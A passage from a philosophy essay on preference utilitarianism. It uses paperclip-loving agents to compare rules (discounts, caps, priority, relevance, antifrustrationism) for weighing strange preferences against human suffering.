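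In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discusses a similar case, a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls says we would naturally look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and there is no practical way to change this, then counting grass is what is good for him.

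Rawls can be this tolerant because his theory of justice doesn't add up what is good for each person. The man is entitled to the same liberties as everybody else and a fair share of income, and he can use them to count grass. Nobody has to decide whether counting grass is as worthwhile as poetry. This works well partly because counting grass is cheap and the man can do it himself. It wouldn't help us decide what to do for someone who wanted something only we could provide.

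The grass counter also enjoys what he does, unlike Quinn's man who turns on radios. If the radio man's preference doesn't matter, perhaps preferences never matter in themselves.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, avoids this conclusion by drawing the same distinction as Mogensen and counting only desires for things that genuinely attract us. The man isn't attracted to the prospect of radios being on, so we don't have to count his desire.

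This answer doesn't depend on whether radios are worth turning on. If the man were thrilled by the thought of radios playing in empty rooms, he would benefit when they played. Heathwood's distinction therefore gives us no reason to exclude a conscious agent that is passionately attracted to paperclips.

Imagine a man who wants there to be an even number of tennis balls in a box on the other side of the world. The number is odd, and he will never see the box or hear about it. He hopes and prays for another ball, and sometimes weeps about it, so his preference is more than a disposition to act in a certain way. If you were standing next to the box with a spare ball, you might well be glad to put it in. You could feel some sympathy for him, especially if you tried to imagine caring about the box as he does.

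But putting a ball in a box takes very little effort. Your willingness to do it suggests that you give the man's preference some weight, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much. Suppose instead that adding the ball took as much time and money as treating a stranger's illness, and that the stranger wanted to recover exactly as much as the man wants an even number. If you would help the stranger, you are either discounting the man's preference or doubting that he wants the extra ball that badly. His weeping may also mislead us by making us want to comfort him. The extra ball can't comfort him, because he won't know we added it.

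His preference may seem worthless because it is about something pointless or something so far away. Scanlon notes that we can have desires about the chemical composition of a star, or about whether Julius Caesar was honest. It would be odd to say that my life goes better because a star contains the elements I want it to contain, unless I am an astronomer who has devoted her life to a theory about it. Scanlon is objecting that the star has too little to do with my life, and chemistry isn't a pointless thing to care about. To test for pointlessness alone, we could put the box in the man's kitchen. Many people would then find it much more natural to say that the extra ball is good *for him*, though they still couldn't see why he wants it.

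### Reasons for wanting things

Scanlon has another argument that bears more directly on pointless preferences. When we want something, we usually think the reason to get it is whatever makes it seem desirable, not the fact that we want it. A mourner wants a memorial because she thinks the dead deserve to be remembered. If I ask her why she is raising money for it, she will talk about the dead, and it would be strange if she talked only about her own desire.

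Scanlon uses this to question whether desires determine well-being, but we could extend it to preferences in general. If we also look for our reasons in whatever makes the thing seem desirable, we can see a reason to help the mourner, because we too think it is good to remember the dead. We may not see any comparable reason to cover a moon in paperclips. This seems to me a better argument for discounting pointless preferences than calling them silly.

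The paperclip agent could reply that it may see something in paperclips that we are poorly equipped to appreciate, just as someone with no ear for music can't see the point of a concert hall. Tomasik makes a similar point about his pi-computing aliens. It may seem preposterous for a preference utilitarian to care about their project, but he finds some things other humans care about no less absurd.

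Tomasik also says that to respect preferences he doesn't share, he has to put his empathy aside and picture the other mind as a black box that has reached a conclusion. If he looks too closely at the conclusion, he is tempted to replace it with his own feelings, a temptation he thinks he should resist. On the argument from reasons, though, we should look closely at what someone wants, and if we find nothing to recommend it, that is relevant.

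Who is right depends partly on whether some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are, a paperclip agent could be making a mistake. People who deny that there are such things can still count some preferences more than others. Lenman argues that subjectivism about value, in its most plausible forms, doesn't make preferences the only thing that determines value. A subjectivist may value friendship and wild places without valuing whatever anybody happens to prefer. She can give the steel to the mourners because she cares about memorials, but she can't add that the paperclip agents are wrong, and they will reasonably complain that her tastes decided the matter.

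### What reflection would change

Scanlon accepts that some pointless preferences would disappear if their holders thought clearly. If we fully understood what was at issue, probably not many of us would care what Napoleon's favourite colour was. But other pointless preferences would survive, so clear thinking would not free us from having to judge other people's preferences. For example, I might admire a woman I have never met and want her struggles to end in success, and learning more about her might make me want it even more.

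Idealising preferences can also bring judgements of worth back in. Suppose I would very much want to learn French if I fully appreciated how speaking it would change my life. Learning French would then probably be good for me. But Scanlon asks what role this desire plays, since I don't have it. One answer is that it is only evidence that French is worth learning. The conversations and books French would open up make it worth learning, and I would want to learn it because I would notice this. If that is why idealised preferences matter, a theory based on them already relies on some things being worth wanting.

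Idealising a preference helps most when part of its holder already objects to it. Tomasik gives the example of drug addicts who crave another dose and wish they didn't. Their wish not to have the craving can override it, or at least compete with it. He suspects that most preferences that look perverse simply haven't been idealised.

His pig that wants to be tortured is a harder case. He stipulates that the pig's desire isn't mistaken and doesn't come from any pleasure. More information is unlikely to change the pig's mind, since it already knows what torture is like, but more self-understanding might. If the pig could reflect on its agony, it might want to lose the desire that keeps causing it. We could stipulate that even this wiser pig still wants to be tortured. Then idealising would fail, but the pig would still be in agony, and by Scanlon's standard relief would be its most urgent interest.

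Neither remedy works for the paperclip agent. By stipulation, it still wants paperclips after full reflection. It knows that paperclips on an empty moon will never hold any papers together. No part of it suffers when it gets paperclips, and it has no secret wish to want something else.

A more ambitious kind of reflection might have the agent spend a thousand years making friends, listening to music and having children before we ask it again what it wants. Perhaps it would come to prefer these things. Tomasik thinks choosing some plausible way of idealising preferences is better than giving up on idealising them. But if we chose this one because it turns paperclip agents into creatures like us, we would be filtering out preferences for paperclips without admitting it. We ought to be willing to undergo the equivalent treatment ourselves, and few of us would accept that our real preferences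 are those we would have after a thousand years of being taught to love paperclips.

### An agent that needs only paperclips

Since reflection won't remove the agent's preference, we have to decide how urgent it is. Most people's lists of urgent needs include food, shelter and medicine but not paperclips, but those lists are for humans. A machine that runs on sunlight has no use for food, and it would be absurd to give its claim to food priority over its claim to paperclips. Food is urgent for us because without it we weaken, suffer and eventually die.

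This suggests that a thing is urgent for an agent if going without it would cause the agent pain, serious incapacity or death. Paperclips could be urgent for an agent whose body would fall apart without a regular supply of them. It would need paperclips as we need food, and it would be prejudice to rank its claim lower because we use them to hold paper together. By the same standard, an agent that lives comfortably without paperclips, and merely wants there to be more of them on a distant moon, doesn't need them.

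The agent might object that paperclips are the only thing it cares about, so nothing could be more urgent for it. A human who doesn't get her monument may still have her health, friends and hobbies. But if we discount the agent's only preference, it may never have a strong claim on anyone.

Suppose we multiply the strength of urgent preferences by 1 and the strength of all others by 0.1. A woman wants food with strength 10 and a monument with strength 10. An agent wants only paperclips, with strength 20. If both get everything they want, she contributes 10 + 1 = 11 to the total and the agent contributes 2, even though their preferences add up to the same strength. The agent may feel that we are treating it as less important than her.

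I doubt that this description is right. Someone who never falls ill never has a claim to medicine, but we don't think less of him, and most of us envy him. An agent that can't starve or be in pain is lucky in the same way. If it later became able to feel pain, its claim to relief would count as much as the woman's.

Answering the agent's objection by counting anything central to someone's life as urgent would make the monument urgent too, since the man cares about it enough to go hungry for it. If "central" just means "most wanted", urgency is the same as strength, and we can no longer explain why his claim to stone is weaker than his neighbour's claim to food.

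Scanlon's remark about peripheral and idiosyncratic tastes raises a different difficulty. In the case where 99.99 per cent of all agents want paperclips, wanting them is normal, and the few people who care about monuments and music are eccentric. If preferences lost their urgency by being unusual, a paperclip factory could become more urgent just because paperclip agents had become more common. Urgency would then depend on how many agents share a preference, which is what a standard of urgency was supposed to help us avoid. A standard based on pain, incapacity and death doesn't change with the size of the majority, because being tortured is as bad for the victim in a world of paperclip agents as it is in ours.

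Even an agent that needs paperclips needs only a limited number. If it needs one box a year to hold its body together, it has an urgent claim to that box, just as each of us has an urgent claim to a certain amount of food. But it would still want more, and it could do without nearly all the paperclips it wants.

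## Discounts, caps and priority rules

Even if we decide that an agent's wish for more paperclips than it needs should count for less than an equally strong wish to escape pain, we still have to choose a rule for weighing the two, and the possible rules give very different results as the number of agents grows. We can test them on the original case, where one person's preference against being tortured has strength 1,000,000 and each of *n* agents wants a paperclip factory with strength 1.

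We also need a second test, for rules that are too harsh on the agents. You have an unused piece of wire in your drawer. A million distant agents each have a preference, again of strength 1, that you bend it into a paperclip. Nobody else wants the wire, and your only objection is the slight nuisance of getting up, which has strength 0.01. Anyone who would put the extra tennis ball in the box would presumably get up and bend the wire.

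### A fixed discount

The simplest rule multiplies every preference for paperclips by the same factor. If the factor is *f* and each of *n* agents wants the paperclips with strength *s*, their preferences add up to *n* × *f* × *s*. They outweigh an opposing preference of strength *S* when this total is greater than *S*, which means that

*n* > *S* / (*f* × *s*).

On the content-neutral view *f* is 1, and the factory wins with more than 1,000,000 agents. With a factor of 0.001 it wins with more than 1,000,000,000. A smaller factor raises the threshold, but every factor above zero has one. Stronger preferences can also offset the discount. If each agent wants the paperclips with strength 1,000, the threshold with a factor of 0.001 is again 1,000,000.

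Discount factors that seem reasonable in mild cases make little difference here. With the factor of a quarter used in the steel dispute, the factory still outweighs the rescue once there are more than four million agents.

In the world where 9.999 billion agents want paperclips, a discount factor of 0.001 cuts the number of people whose torture they outweigh from 9,998 to nine. To stop them from outweighing even one person's torture, the factor would have to be about 0.0001, or 0.00001 if the majority were ten times as large. But a factor chosen this way depends on how many agents hold the preference as well as on what the preference is about.

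Any discount factor below 1 also makes some exchanges that everyone involved wants count as changes for the worse, as happened with food and paperclips. So a fixed discount has this drawback even where it gives the verdict we hoped for.

### Counting paperclips for nothing

A discount factor of zero filters out the agents' preferences entirely, so no number of agents can outweigh the person facing torture. But it also gives a million sincere wishes no weight against your slight reluctance to get up. Even if you didn't mind getting up, those wishes would give you no reason to take the wire out of the drawer.

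Someone might try to get both verdicts with a factor that is tiny but not zero. If we multiply by one ten-millionth, the million wishes about the wire add up to 0.1, which is more than 0.01, so you should bend it. It would now take more than ten trillion agents for the factory to outweigh the torture. This may satisfy anyone who is sure there will never be that many, but not anyone who thinks the number of agents shouldn't matter at all. It also leaves the agents with very little, since a million of them who want a shipment of steel would lose it to one person who wants it with strength 0.2.

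### A cap on the total

We could instead count each agent in full but cap the total weight of their preferences for paperclips. If the cap is 500,000, the person facing torture wins by at least 1,000,000 to 500,000 against any number of agents, and you still have to bend the wire.

Under this rule, the 500,001st agent adds nothing, which seems hard on that agent. We can make the limit more gradual by setting the total at 500,000 × *n* / (*n* + 500,000), where *n* is the number of agents who get the paperclips they want, each with strength 1. The first agent adds almost 1. Once half a million agents have their paperclips, the total is 250,000 and the next agent adds about a quarter. Once 4.5 million have them, the total is 450,000 and the next agent adds about a hundredth.

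So how much an agent counts depends on how many others already have what they want. Suppose we can either give one agent its paperclips or spare its neighbour some discomfort, which the neighbour wants to avoid with strength 0.5. If no other agents have paperclips, we should help the agent. If 4.5 million agents in other galaxies have all the paperclips they want, we should help the neighbour. It is odd that the choice depends on what agents in other galaxies have, when nothing about the agent or its neighbour has changed.

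We could avoid this by applying the cap afresh to each decision, but then it would be easy to get around by splitting one decision into several. Suppose ten factories would each satisfy a different million agents, and building each one means inflicting a tenth of the torture on the victim, who opposes each tenth with strength 100,000. Each time, the agents' preferences outweigh hers, 500,000 to 100,000. After ten decisions she has suffered the whole torture, although the cap would have forbidden us to build all ten factories at once.

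The effect of a cap also depends on which preferences share it. If paperclips, staples and drawing pins each have their own limit of 500,000, enough agents of all three kinds can reach 1,500,000 and outweigh the victim. A joint limit would protect her, but then a paperclip agent counts for less when staple agents are doing well.

### Letting paperclips break ties

A priority rule is stricter than a cap. Under this rule, we choose the option that best satisfies all other preferences in total, and count preferences for paperclips only if there is a tie.

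Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value superiority*, distinguish weak from strong superiority. One kind of good is weakly superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and strongly superior if any amount of it, however small, is. The priority rule makes relief from suffering strongly superior to paperclips. A cap of 500,000 makes it only weakly superior, because relief that people want with a total strength of 600,000 beats any number of paperclips, but relief they want with a total strength of 400,000 doesn't.

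The problem with the priority rule lies in the words "however small". If we start with the preference against torture and keep halving its strength, we pass through preferences as weak as those against serious injuries, toothaches and itches. After 27 halvings, we reach one weaker than your reluctance to get up. According to the priority rule, each of these preferences outweighs those of a trillion paperclip agents. So you would leave the wire in the drawer, just as you would with a factor of zero, unless you didn't mind getting up at all. Exact ties are rare, so the priority rule and a factor of zero will nearly always agree in practice.

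If we give priority only to the wants near the top of the series, then wherever we stop, there will be two neighbouring wants, one twice as strong as the other. No number of agents can outweigh the stronger want, but some number, *m*, can outweigh the weaker. If we can simply add, 2*m* agents outweigh two people who each have the weaker want. Yet no number of agents outweighs one person with the stronger want, even though the total strength on the human side is the same in both cases.

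Critics of priority rules often use a similar series to argue that the worst harms can't have priority over the mildest. Enough slightly milder harms seem to outweigh any given harm, so going down the series should lead to a number of trivial harms that is worse than the first harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses a theorem of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to argue that this doesn't follow. One toothache might be less bad than a large number of headaches, even if a thousand toothaches are worse than any number of headaches. If every step in the series is like this, enough slightly milder harms could outweigh any single harm, and the worst harm could still have priority over the mildest.

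The theorem makes the break less drastic, but *Millian superiorities* concludes that such a series must still contain an abrupt break, at least in some sense. Even the less drastic break is impossible if the ranking satisfies independence, the condition that adding the same thing to both sides never changes which side is better. Ordinary addition satisfies this condition, but the cap violates it, since adding 4.5 million contented agents to both sides changed whether we should help the single agent or its neighbour. So we can make the series gradual only if we give up the simple sum and accept oddities like the astronomer's census.

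Perhaps preferences for paperclips shouldn't even break ties. Suppose two people face torture and we can rescue only one. Rescuing the second would also give a million agents their paperclips, so under the priority rule we should rescue the second. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a similar choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing somebody's sore throat. Many people think we should toss a coin rather than choose on the basis of the sore throat.

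Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, explain this judgement by saying that, without a coin toss, the first person would lose a 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats could outweigh. They think a more serious claim, such as Kamm's example of paralysis in one leg, could break the tie even if it could never outweigh a life.

Under the priority rule, no number of paperclip preferences can outweigh any human want, so it is hard to see how people who accept the rule could let paperclips outweigh an even chance of escaping torture. If Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation is right, paperclips should break ties only when nobody would lose a fair chance of something important, such as when you don't mind whether you bend the wire.

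### Relevant claims

The case of the slightly better dinners showed that part of what troubles people about the factory is the adding up of small claims, which has nothing to do with paperclips. The *relevance view* directly addresses this problem. Mann (2026) illustrates the view with two cases. It seems right to treat a million people's broken fingers rather than one person's broken arm, but wrong to treat a million people's mild headaches rather than save one person's life.

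The best-known version is the principle that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works as follows:

1. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
3. Her claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
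4. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

This raises the question of how strong a claim must be to count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases the answer on what a person may do for herself. If you were about to become paraplegic, you would be allowed to spend your own resources on preventing it instead of saving a stranger's life, but you wouldn't be allowed to let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh a death, while headaches aren't relevant and can't outweigh a death in any number.

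Many people seem to agree. In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9 per cent of 532 respondents gave this pattern of answers, and only 4.1 per cent thought that enough of either ailment could outweigh a death. Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so he doesn't claim that they were typical. He also mentions the outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials planning the state's Medicaid programme recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

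The relevance view limits the power of numbers only for weak claims, whatever those claims are about. Suppose we measure a claim by how strongly its holder wants the thing, and count it as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. (Voorhoeve gives no such figure.) An agent that wants the paperclip factory with strength 1 has an irrelevant claim, so the person facing torture wins against any number of such agents. She would also win against any number of people who wanted slightly better dinners. But if each agent wants the factory with strength 1,000,000, every claim is relevant and two agents are enough to outweigh her.

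Voorhoeve measures claims by well-being rather than desire, but we still have to decide whether paperclips on a distant moon make an agent better off. If whatever an agent wants is good for it, the agents' claims are as strong as their desires, but if only things like health and happiness count, the agents have no claim to the factory.

Voorhoeve's test of what a person may do for herself raises the same question, because he asks us to imagine being in someone's position with *morally proper* desires and emotions, whereas Hare would have us imagine being the agent with all its desires as they are. Suppose an agent can either build a paperclip factory with its own steel or save a stranger from torture. Before we can use Voorhoeve's test to judge whether it may build the factory, we have to decide whether it is proper to want paperclips that badly.

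The relevance view therefore needs a measure of strength that already takes content into account, such as Scanlon's urgency, and with one it does better than a discount alone. Suppose we multiply the strength of preferences for paperclips by 0.001 and keep the requirement of a tenth. An agent that wants the factory as much as the victim wants to escape torture now has a claim of strength 1,000 against her 1,000,000. This is less than a tenth, so the claim is irrelevant, however many such agents there are. In the case of the wire, each agent's claim has a strength of 0.001, which is a tenth of the strength of your reluctance to get up. These claims are therefore relevant, and a million of them add up to 1,000, so you should bend the wire.

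This combination gives both of the verdicts we wanted, but it has trouble with more than two options. Suppose we can do only one of the following:

- **Rescue** one person from torture, a claim of strength 1,000,000.
- **Treat** 20 people with broken legs, whose claims have strength 100,000 each and add up to 2,000,000.
- **Build** a factory for 300 agents who want it so badly that, even after the discount, their claims have strength 10,000 each and add up to 3,000,000.

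The broken legs are relevant to the torture and outweigh it, and the agents' claims are relevant to the broken legs and outweigh them. But the agents' claims are irrelevant to the torture, so the rescue beats the factory. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, discusses a similar cycle involving a life, a hundred serious injuries and a million headaches. Each option loses to another, so it is hard to see how we could be permitted to choose any of them.

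Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The claim of the person facing torture makes the agents' claims irrelevant, so we should treat the broken legs. If we couldn't rescue her, we should build the factory instead. What we should do therefore depends on whether we can rescue her, even though we won't rescue her in either case.

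He replies that ordinary morality contains similar cases. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker because you prefer to live alone. Then an old friend asks to stay with you, as you once promised he could. You may not refuse him just to keep your privacy, but you may take in the asylum seeker and tell your friend that the room is full. His request changes what you may do even if you don't grant it. Mann isn't persuaded. She thinks a claim can be relevant only in comparison with one particular alternative, not with the whole set of options.

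Voorhoeve's reply seems reasonable for a theory of what we owe to individuals, but it is less useful to a utilitarian, who wants to rank outcomes. The option of helping somebody else can't change whether treating the broken legs leads to a better outcome than building the factory.

### Being nicer than Clippy

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith takes a middle position without offering a formula like those above. He rejects pure preference utilitarianism, partly because of paperclip agents and sadists, but he thinks the preferences of agents very different from us still have some weight in themselves. If aliens don't want us to kill them, that alone is some reason not to. He also thinks we should be willing to help them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice.

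Carlsmith's main example is a community of kind, co-operative, law-abiding humans who like paperclips and spend their own money filling their garages and back gardens with boxes of them. A liberal society has no more reason to stop them than to stop people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Likewise, a human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, where nobody suffered, should mostly leave them alone, even if he thought there were much better uses for the steel.

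Carlsmith can favor tolerance without thinking that paperclips are as good as anything else. He imagines that the paperclip lovers gradually become the most powerful group, without breaking any laws or mistreating anyone, and that most of the universe's resources end up as paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of disaster from one in which they killed everybody else and took their property.

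The other rules don't draw this distinction between leaving agents alone and giving them what they want. They set how much a preference adds to a total, regardless of who owns the steel. On Carlsmith's view, we can object to confiscating the agents' steel without having a duty to send them ours. His position clearly favours bending the wire, and it gives us no reason to let someone be tortured for the sake of a factory.

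His recommendation for cases in between is less clear, because "cheap" could mean two things. If it means that we lose little *per agent*, we have a fixed discount again. A loss of 0.001 for each of a billion agents adds up to 1,000,000, as much as the torture. If it means that we lose little *in total*, we have something like a cap, and each agent's share shrinks as their number grows. A reader commenting below the essay suggests letting people have their paperclips as long as this doesn't greatly reduce anybody else's utility. That would protect the person facing torture, but it leaves open how many small losses we may spread over other people.

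Carlsmith admits that he has no settled way to balance different agents' preferences. He asks, for instance, whether we may tax rich paperclip lovers to help many poor agents who want staples. His position is therefore less exact than the others, but each of the exact rules gives at least one answer that is hard to accept.

The following table compares the rules. Unless it says otherwise, each agent's preference has strength 1.

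| Rule | When does the factory outweigh the torture? | Should you bend the wire? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral sum | Above 1,000,000 agents | Yes | Enough mild wishes justify letting someone be tortured |
| Fixed discount of 0.001 | Above 1,000,000,000 agents | Yes | Only moves the threshold |
| Factor of zero | Never | No | Sincere wishes don't justify even the slightest effort |
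| Cap of 500,000 | Never | Yes | An agent counts for less when others already have their paperclips |
| Priority rule | Never | Only if you don't mind at all | The weakest human want beats any number of agents |
| Relevance, measured by strength of desire | Never, but two agents are enough if each has strength 1,000,000 | Yes | Ignores what the preference is about |
| Relevance, with a discount of 0.001 | Never, unless each agent's desire is at least 100 times as strong as the victim's | Yes | An option we won't choose can change what we should do |
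| Carlsmith's position | Not for the sake of maximising satisfaction | Yes | Doesn't say how much help is enough |

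## Making new preferences in order to satisfy them

The rules for weighing paperclips against pain take the number of agents as given. But someone who wants the paperclip factory could make more agents who want it too. If 900,000 agents each want the factory with strength 1, they lose to one person whose preference against being tortured has strength 1,000,000. If another 100,001 agents who want the factory are built first, they win. With a fixed discount of 0.001, the same method would still work, but it would require building about a billion agents.

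There are easier ways to raise the total. Zinke points out that we can satisfy preferences by changing either the facts or what people want, and argues that the second sometimes seems right. It may be kind, for example, to help an injured dancer stop wanting to perform. But if we could alter preferences at will, we could raise the total without a factory, by filling the universe with agents who want everything to be exactly as it already is.

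### Getting what you want, and what you want

Whether this would do any good depends on what a preference utilitarian thinks is valuable. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debate two answers. Suppose we want the rainforests to survive, and want this for its own sake. Österberg thinks the valuable thing is that we get what we want. Rabinowicz thinks it is the survival of the rainforests, which is valuable because we want it. We can call these the satisfaction reading and the object reading.

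The difference is easy to miss because, as long as we want the rainforests to survive, we get what we want if and only if they do. Rabinowicz (1996), in a Swedish article on the same subject, notes that this connection depends on what we want. If we all stopped caring about rainforests, their survival would no longer satisfy our preference, but Rabinowicz thinks it would still be valuable, provided that we now want them to survive even if we stop caring.

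Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, applies the distinction to what is good for a person. In one example, Ronnie wants to dance at a party. On the object view, dancing is good for him, while on the rival view the good is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. The two views can agree completely about how well off Ronnie is, but Van Weelden thinks the object view fits Ronnie's own attitudes better, since the dancing is what appeals to him.

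The readings disagree about whether it is good to make new preferences in order to satisfy them. Tomasik imagines giving everyone the preference that 2+2=4. On the satisfaction reading, this makes the world better. If eight billion people each gain the preference at a strength of only 0.001, the total rises by 8,000,000, as much as from rescuing eight people from torture. On the object reading, as Tomasik describes it, we should bring about what existing agents want. Unless they want the extra preference, giving it to them achieves nothing, and it does harm if it uses time or money that could have gone towards something they do want.

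One might object that nobody can really prefer that 2+2=4, because it could not be false. We can instead use a preference that the Moon keep circling the Earth, which could go unsatisfied but is just as easy to satisfy.

It is also unclear how to count such preferences. Tomasik observes that people seem to have infinitely many preferences they never think about, such as not wanting an elephant to hold them upside down by its trunk. If all of these count, everyone already has infinitely many satisfied preferences. If only the preferences people are thinking about count, we could make agents who think about the Moon all day.

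Making agents last longer would have a similar effect to making more of them. Tomasik suggests weighting a preference by how long its holder has it, so a being that wants the same thing for a billion years counts for far more than one that exists for a millisecond. A paperclip agent built to last 10,000 years would then count a hundred times as much as one built to last a century. Tomasik admits that the proposal may be counterintuitive, since it could favour helping the old over helping the young.

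### Why not just adopt the object reading?

The object reading blocks all of these schemes, but it may not be a form of utilitarianism. Rabinowicz and Österberg trace the two readings to different views of moral thinking. A benevolent spectator sets aside her own concerns and wishes everyone well, so she values the satisfaction of their preferences. A participant imagines herself in each person's position and takes on their preferences, so she values the rainforests themselves.

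McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find it puzzling that a spectator who stops caring about the things people want when she stands back should still care whether they get them. They think the satisfaction reading comes more simply from two ideas, that what matters is how well lives go and that lives go well when people get what they want. The object reading drops the idea that only lives matter. On this reading, a world with no sentient beings would be valuable if we preferred it, even though it would be good for nobody.

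Van Roojen (1996) points to situations where people want different things from what we actually want. Rabinowicz lets our actual preferences determine what is valuable in every possible situation. Suppose everyone who actually exists wants memorials and nobody wants paperclips. The object reading then implies that memorials would be valuable and paperclips worthless even in a possible world whose inhabitants all want paperclips. So the object reading, like a filter, gives those inhabitants' preferences for paperclips no weight in judging their world.

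Van Roojen suggests that a benevolent person would instead want the people in each situation to have whatever *they* would want there. This is fairer to the paperclip agents, but it weakens the protection against manufactured preferences. If we make a population that loves the Moon's orbit, the orbit is valuable in the world we have made, so it is harder to explain why making that population was pointless.

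### An addictive drug and a red tree

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that someone offers to improve your life by getting you addicted to a drug. The drug gives you no pleasure, only an extremely strong desire for the next dose, and you will have a lifetime's supply. Suppose that without the drug, the strengths of your satisfied preferences would add up to 100,000 over the rest of your life. If you want each dose with strength 10 and take one every day for fifty years, the doses add about 182,500, which nearly triples the total. Parfit thinks the drug would not improve your life.

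His explanation is that we also have global preferences, which are about our lives as a whole or large parts of them. You would rather live without the addiction, and this preference can determine which life is better for you, however many desires the drug would let you satisfy. The argument doesn't assume that drugs are unworthy, since it would also apply to poetry if you didn't want to develop a craving for it.

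But whoever makes the drug could also make you glad to be an addict. And a newly built agent has no earlier preferences for us to consult.

Even if it was wrong to create a preference, we may still have good reason to satisfy it. Getting you addicted and then withholding the drug would be worse than getting you addicted and supplying it. Likewise, a torture victim would much rather never have had a reason to want the torture to stop, but once she wants it to stop, it matters enormously that somebody stops it.

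Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) gives a simpler case. We paint a tree red, then give someone a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but we don't seem to have done her or anyone else any good. Fehige concludes that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

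If we keep the measure of strength and leave out content factors, the value of an outcome on this view is

−Σ strength × (1 − degree of satisfaction).

Under antifrustrationism, a fully satisfied preference contributes 0 and a fully frustrated one contributes minus its strength. The total is the content-neutral sum minus the combined strength of all preferences. When the same preferences exist whatever we do, we subtract the same amount from every option, so the ranking doesn't change. Antifrustrationism therefore doesn't help the person facing torture if the paperclip agents already exist.

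The two views give different results when our choice affects which preferences exist. The table also includes a compromise that subtracts half of each new preference's strength from the value of satisfying it, so creating the preference is an improvement only if we satisfy it more than halfway.

| What we create | Content-neutral sum | Half charge | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference of strength 10 that a red tree be red | +10 | +5 | 0 |
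| A million paperclip agents of strength 1, each satisfied to degree 0.001 | +1,000 | −499,000 | −999,000 |
| A person with preferences of total strength 1,000, all satisfied except one of strength 1 | +999 | +499 | −1 |

According to antifrustrationism, creating the million paperclip agents is nearly as bad as having someone tortured, because agents who always want more paperclips are always mostly frustrated. Anyone who worries about people creating agents to win an argument may welcome this result. But the last row is hard to accept, because it implies that it would have been better not to create a person who has almost everything she wants.

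The same is true of whole worlds. Imagine ten billion people who have everything they want, except that one of them wishes it hadn't rained on her picnic. On Fehige's view, an empty world scores 0 and theirs scores slightly less, so the empty world is better. Fehige can reply that an empty world contains nobody who is missing anything. His view also doesn't imply that we should kill everyone, since that would frustrate people's preference to go on living. But each new generation will have some frustrated wishes, and on his view nothing in their own lives can make up for them.

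Tomasik is sure that creating an unfulfilled preference is bad, but unsure whether creating a fulfilled one is good. If we subtract less than a preference's full strength for creating it, then giving people pills that create preferences about trees, and satisfying those preferences, still counts as an improvement. This includes subtracting half, which might seem a sensible middle position.

A better charge won't solve this problem. A flourishing person and someone who has swallowed many pills can have equally strong and equally satisfied preferences. If we look only at strength and satisfaction, we have to value both sets of preferences equally. So anyone who thinks that creating the flourishing person is good but handing out the pills is worthless must look at something else, such as how the preferences arose, how their holders feel or what the preferences are about.

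### What would a possible paperclip agent want?

Perhaps we should make new agents as a favour to them. In *What is altruism towards a paperclipper?*, Carlsmith (2021) raises the puzzle that a possible paperclip agent would rather we made paperclips than made her.

Suppose we have enough steel to make either a thousand paperclips or one paperclip agent, who wouldn't produce any paperclips herself. If we build her, she will wish we had made the paperclips instead. She doesn't care about existing or about having satisfied preferences. On the satisfaction reading, we can still improve the world by building her and leaving a few paperclips around, but we can't say we are doing it because she would want us to.

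We can't justify making the paperclips instead by appealing to what she would want if she existed, unless we have some way of deciding which possible agents count. Otherwise we would have to respect what every other possible agent would want too. For each one that wants more paperclips, there is another that wants fewer, and others want staples, so their wishes together give us no direction.

Tomasik suggests judging each option by the preferences of all the past, present and future beings who would exist if we chose it. If we build the paperclip agent but make no paperclips, she will wish we had made some, but if we don't build her, nobody will mind. So we have no reason to build her, and no reason to make paperclips unless somebody who already exists wants them. This conclusion seems right.

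The method is less helpful when the new agents would approve of our choice. Imagine that we could painlessly kill a million people, who each have a preference of strength 10 to go on living, and use their resources to create 20 million paperclip agents, who would each prefer the resulting world with strength 1. If we leave the people alone, they will prefer that we did, with a total strength of 10 million. If we replace them, the agents' 20 million will outweigh the victims' 10 million. Each choice looks right by the standards of those who exist if we make it, so the method doesn't determine which to make.

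### A paperclip agent or nothing

The online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* poses a starker choice, which is whether one intelligent machine that makes paperclips should survive or die too if everything else alive in the solar system, and presumably the universe, dies. It then asks those who would keep the machine whether they would still prefer it to a single bacterium, a population of trilobites or a population of australopithecines, early relatives of humans.

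Many of the replies concern something other than the machine's own value. Some people would destroy it because it might stop intelligent life from evolving again. One would keep it as a sort of memorial to humanity, since humans invented paperclips. To consider only the machine's own value, we have to suppose that the universe will otherwise stay lifeless forever and that nobody cares about memorials.

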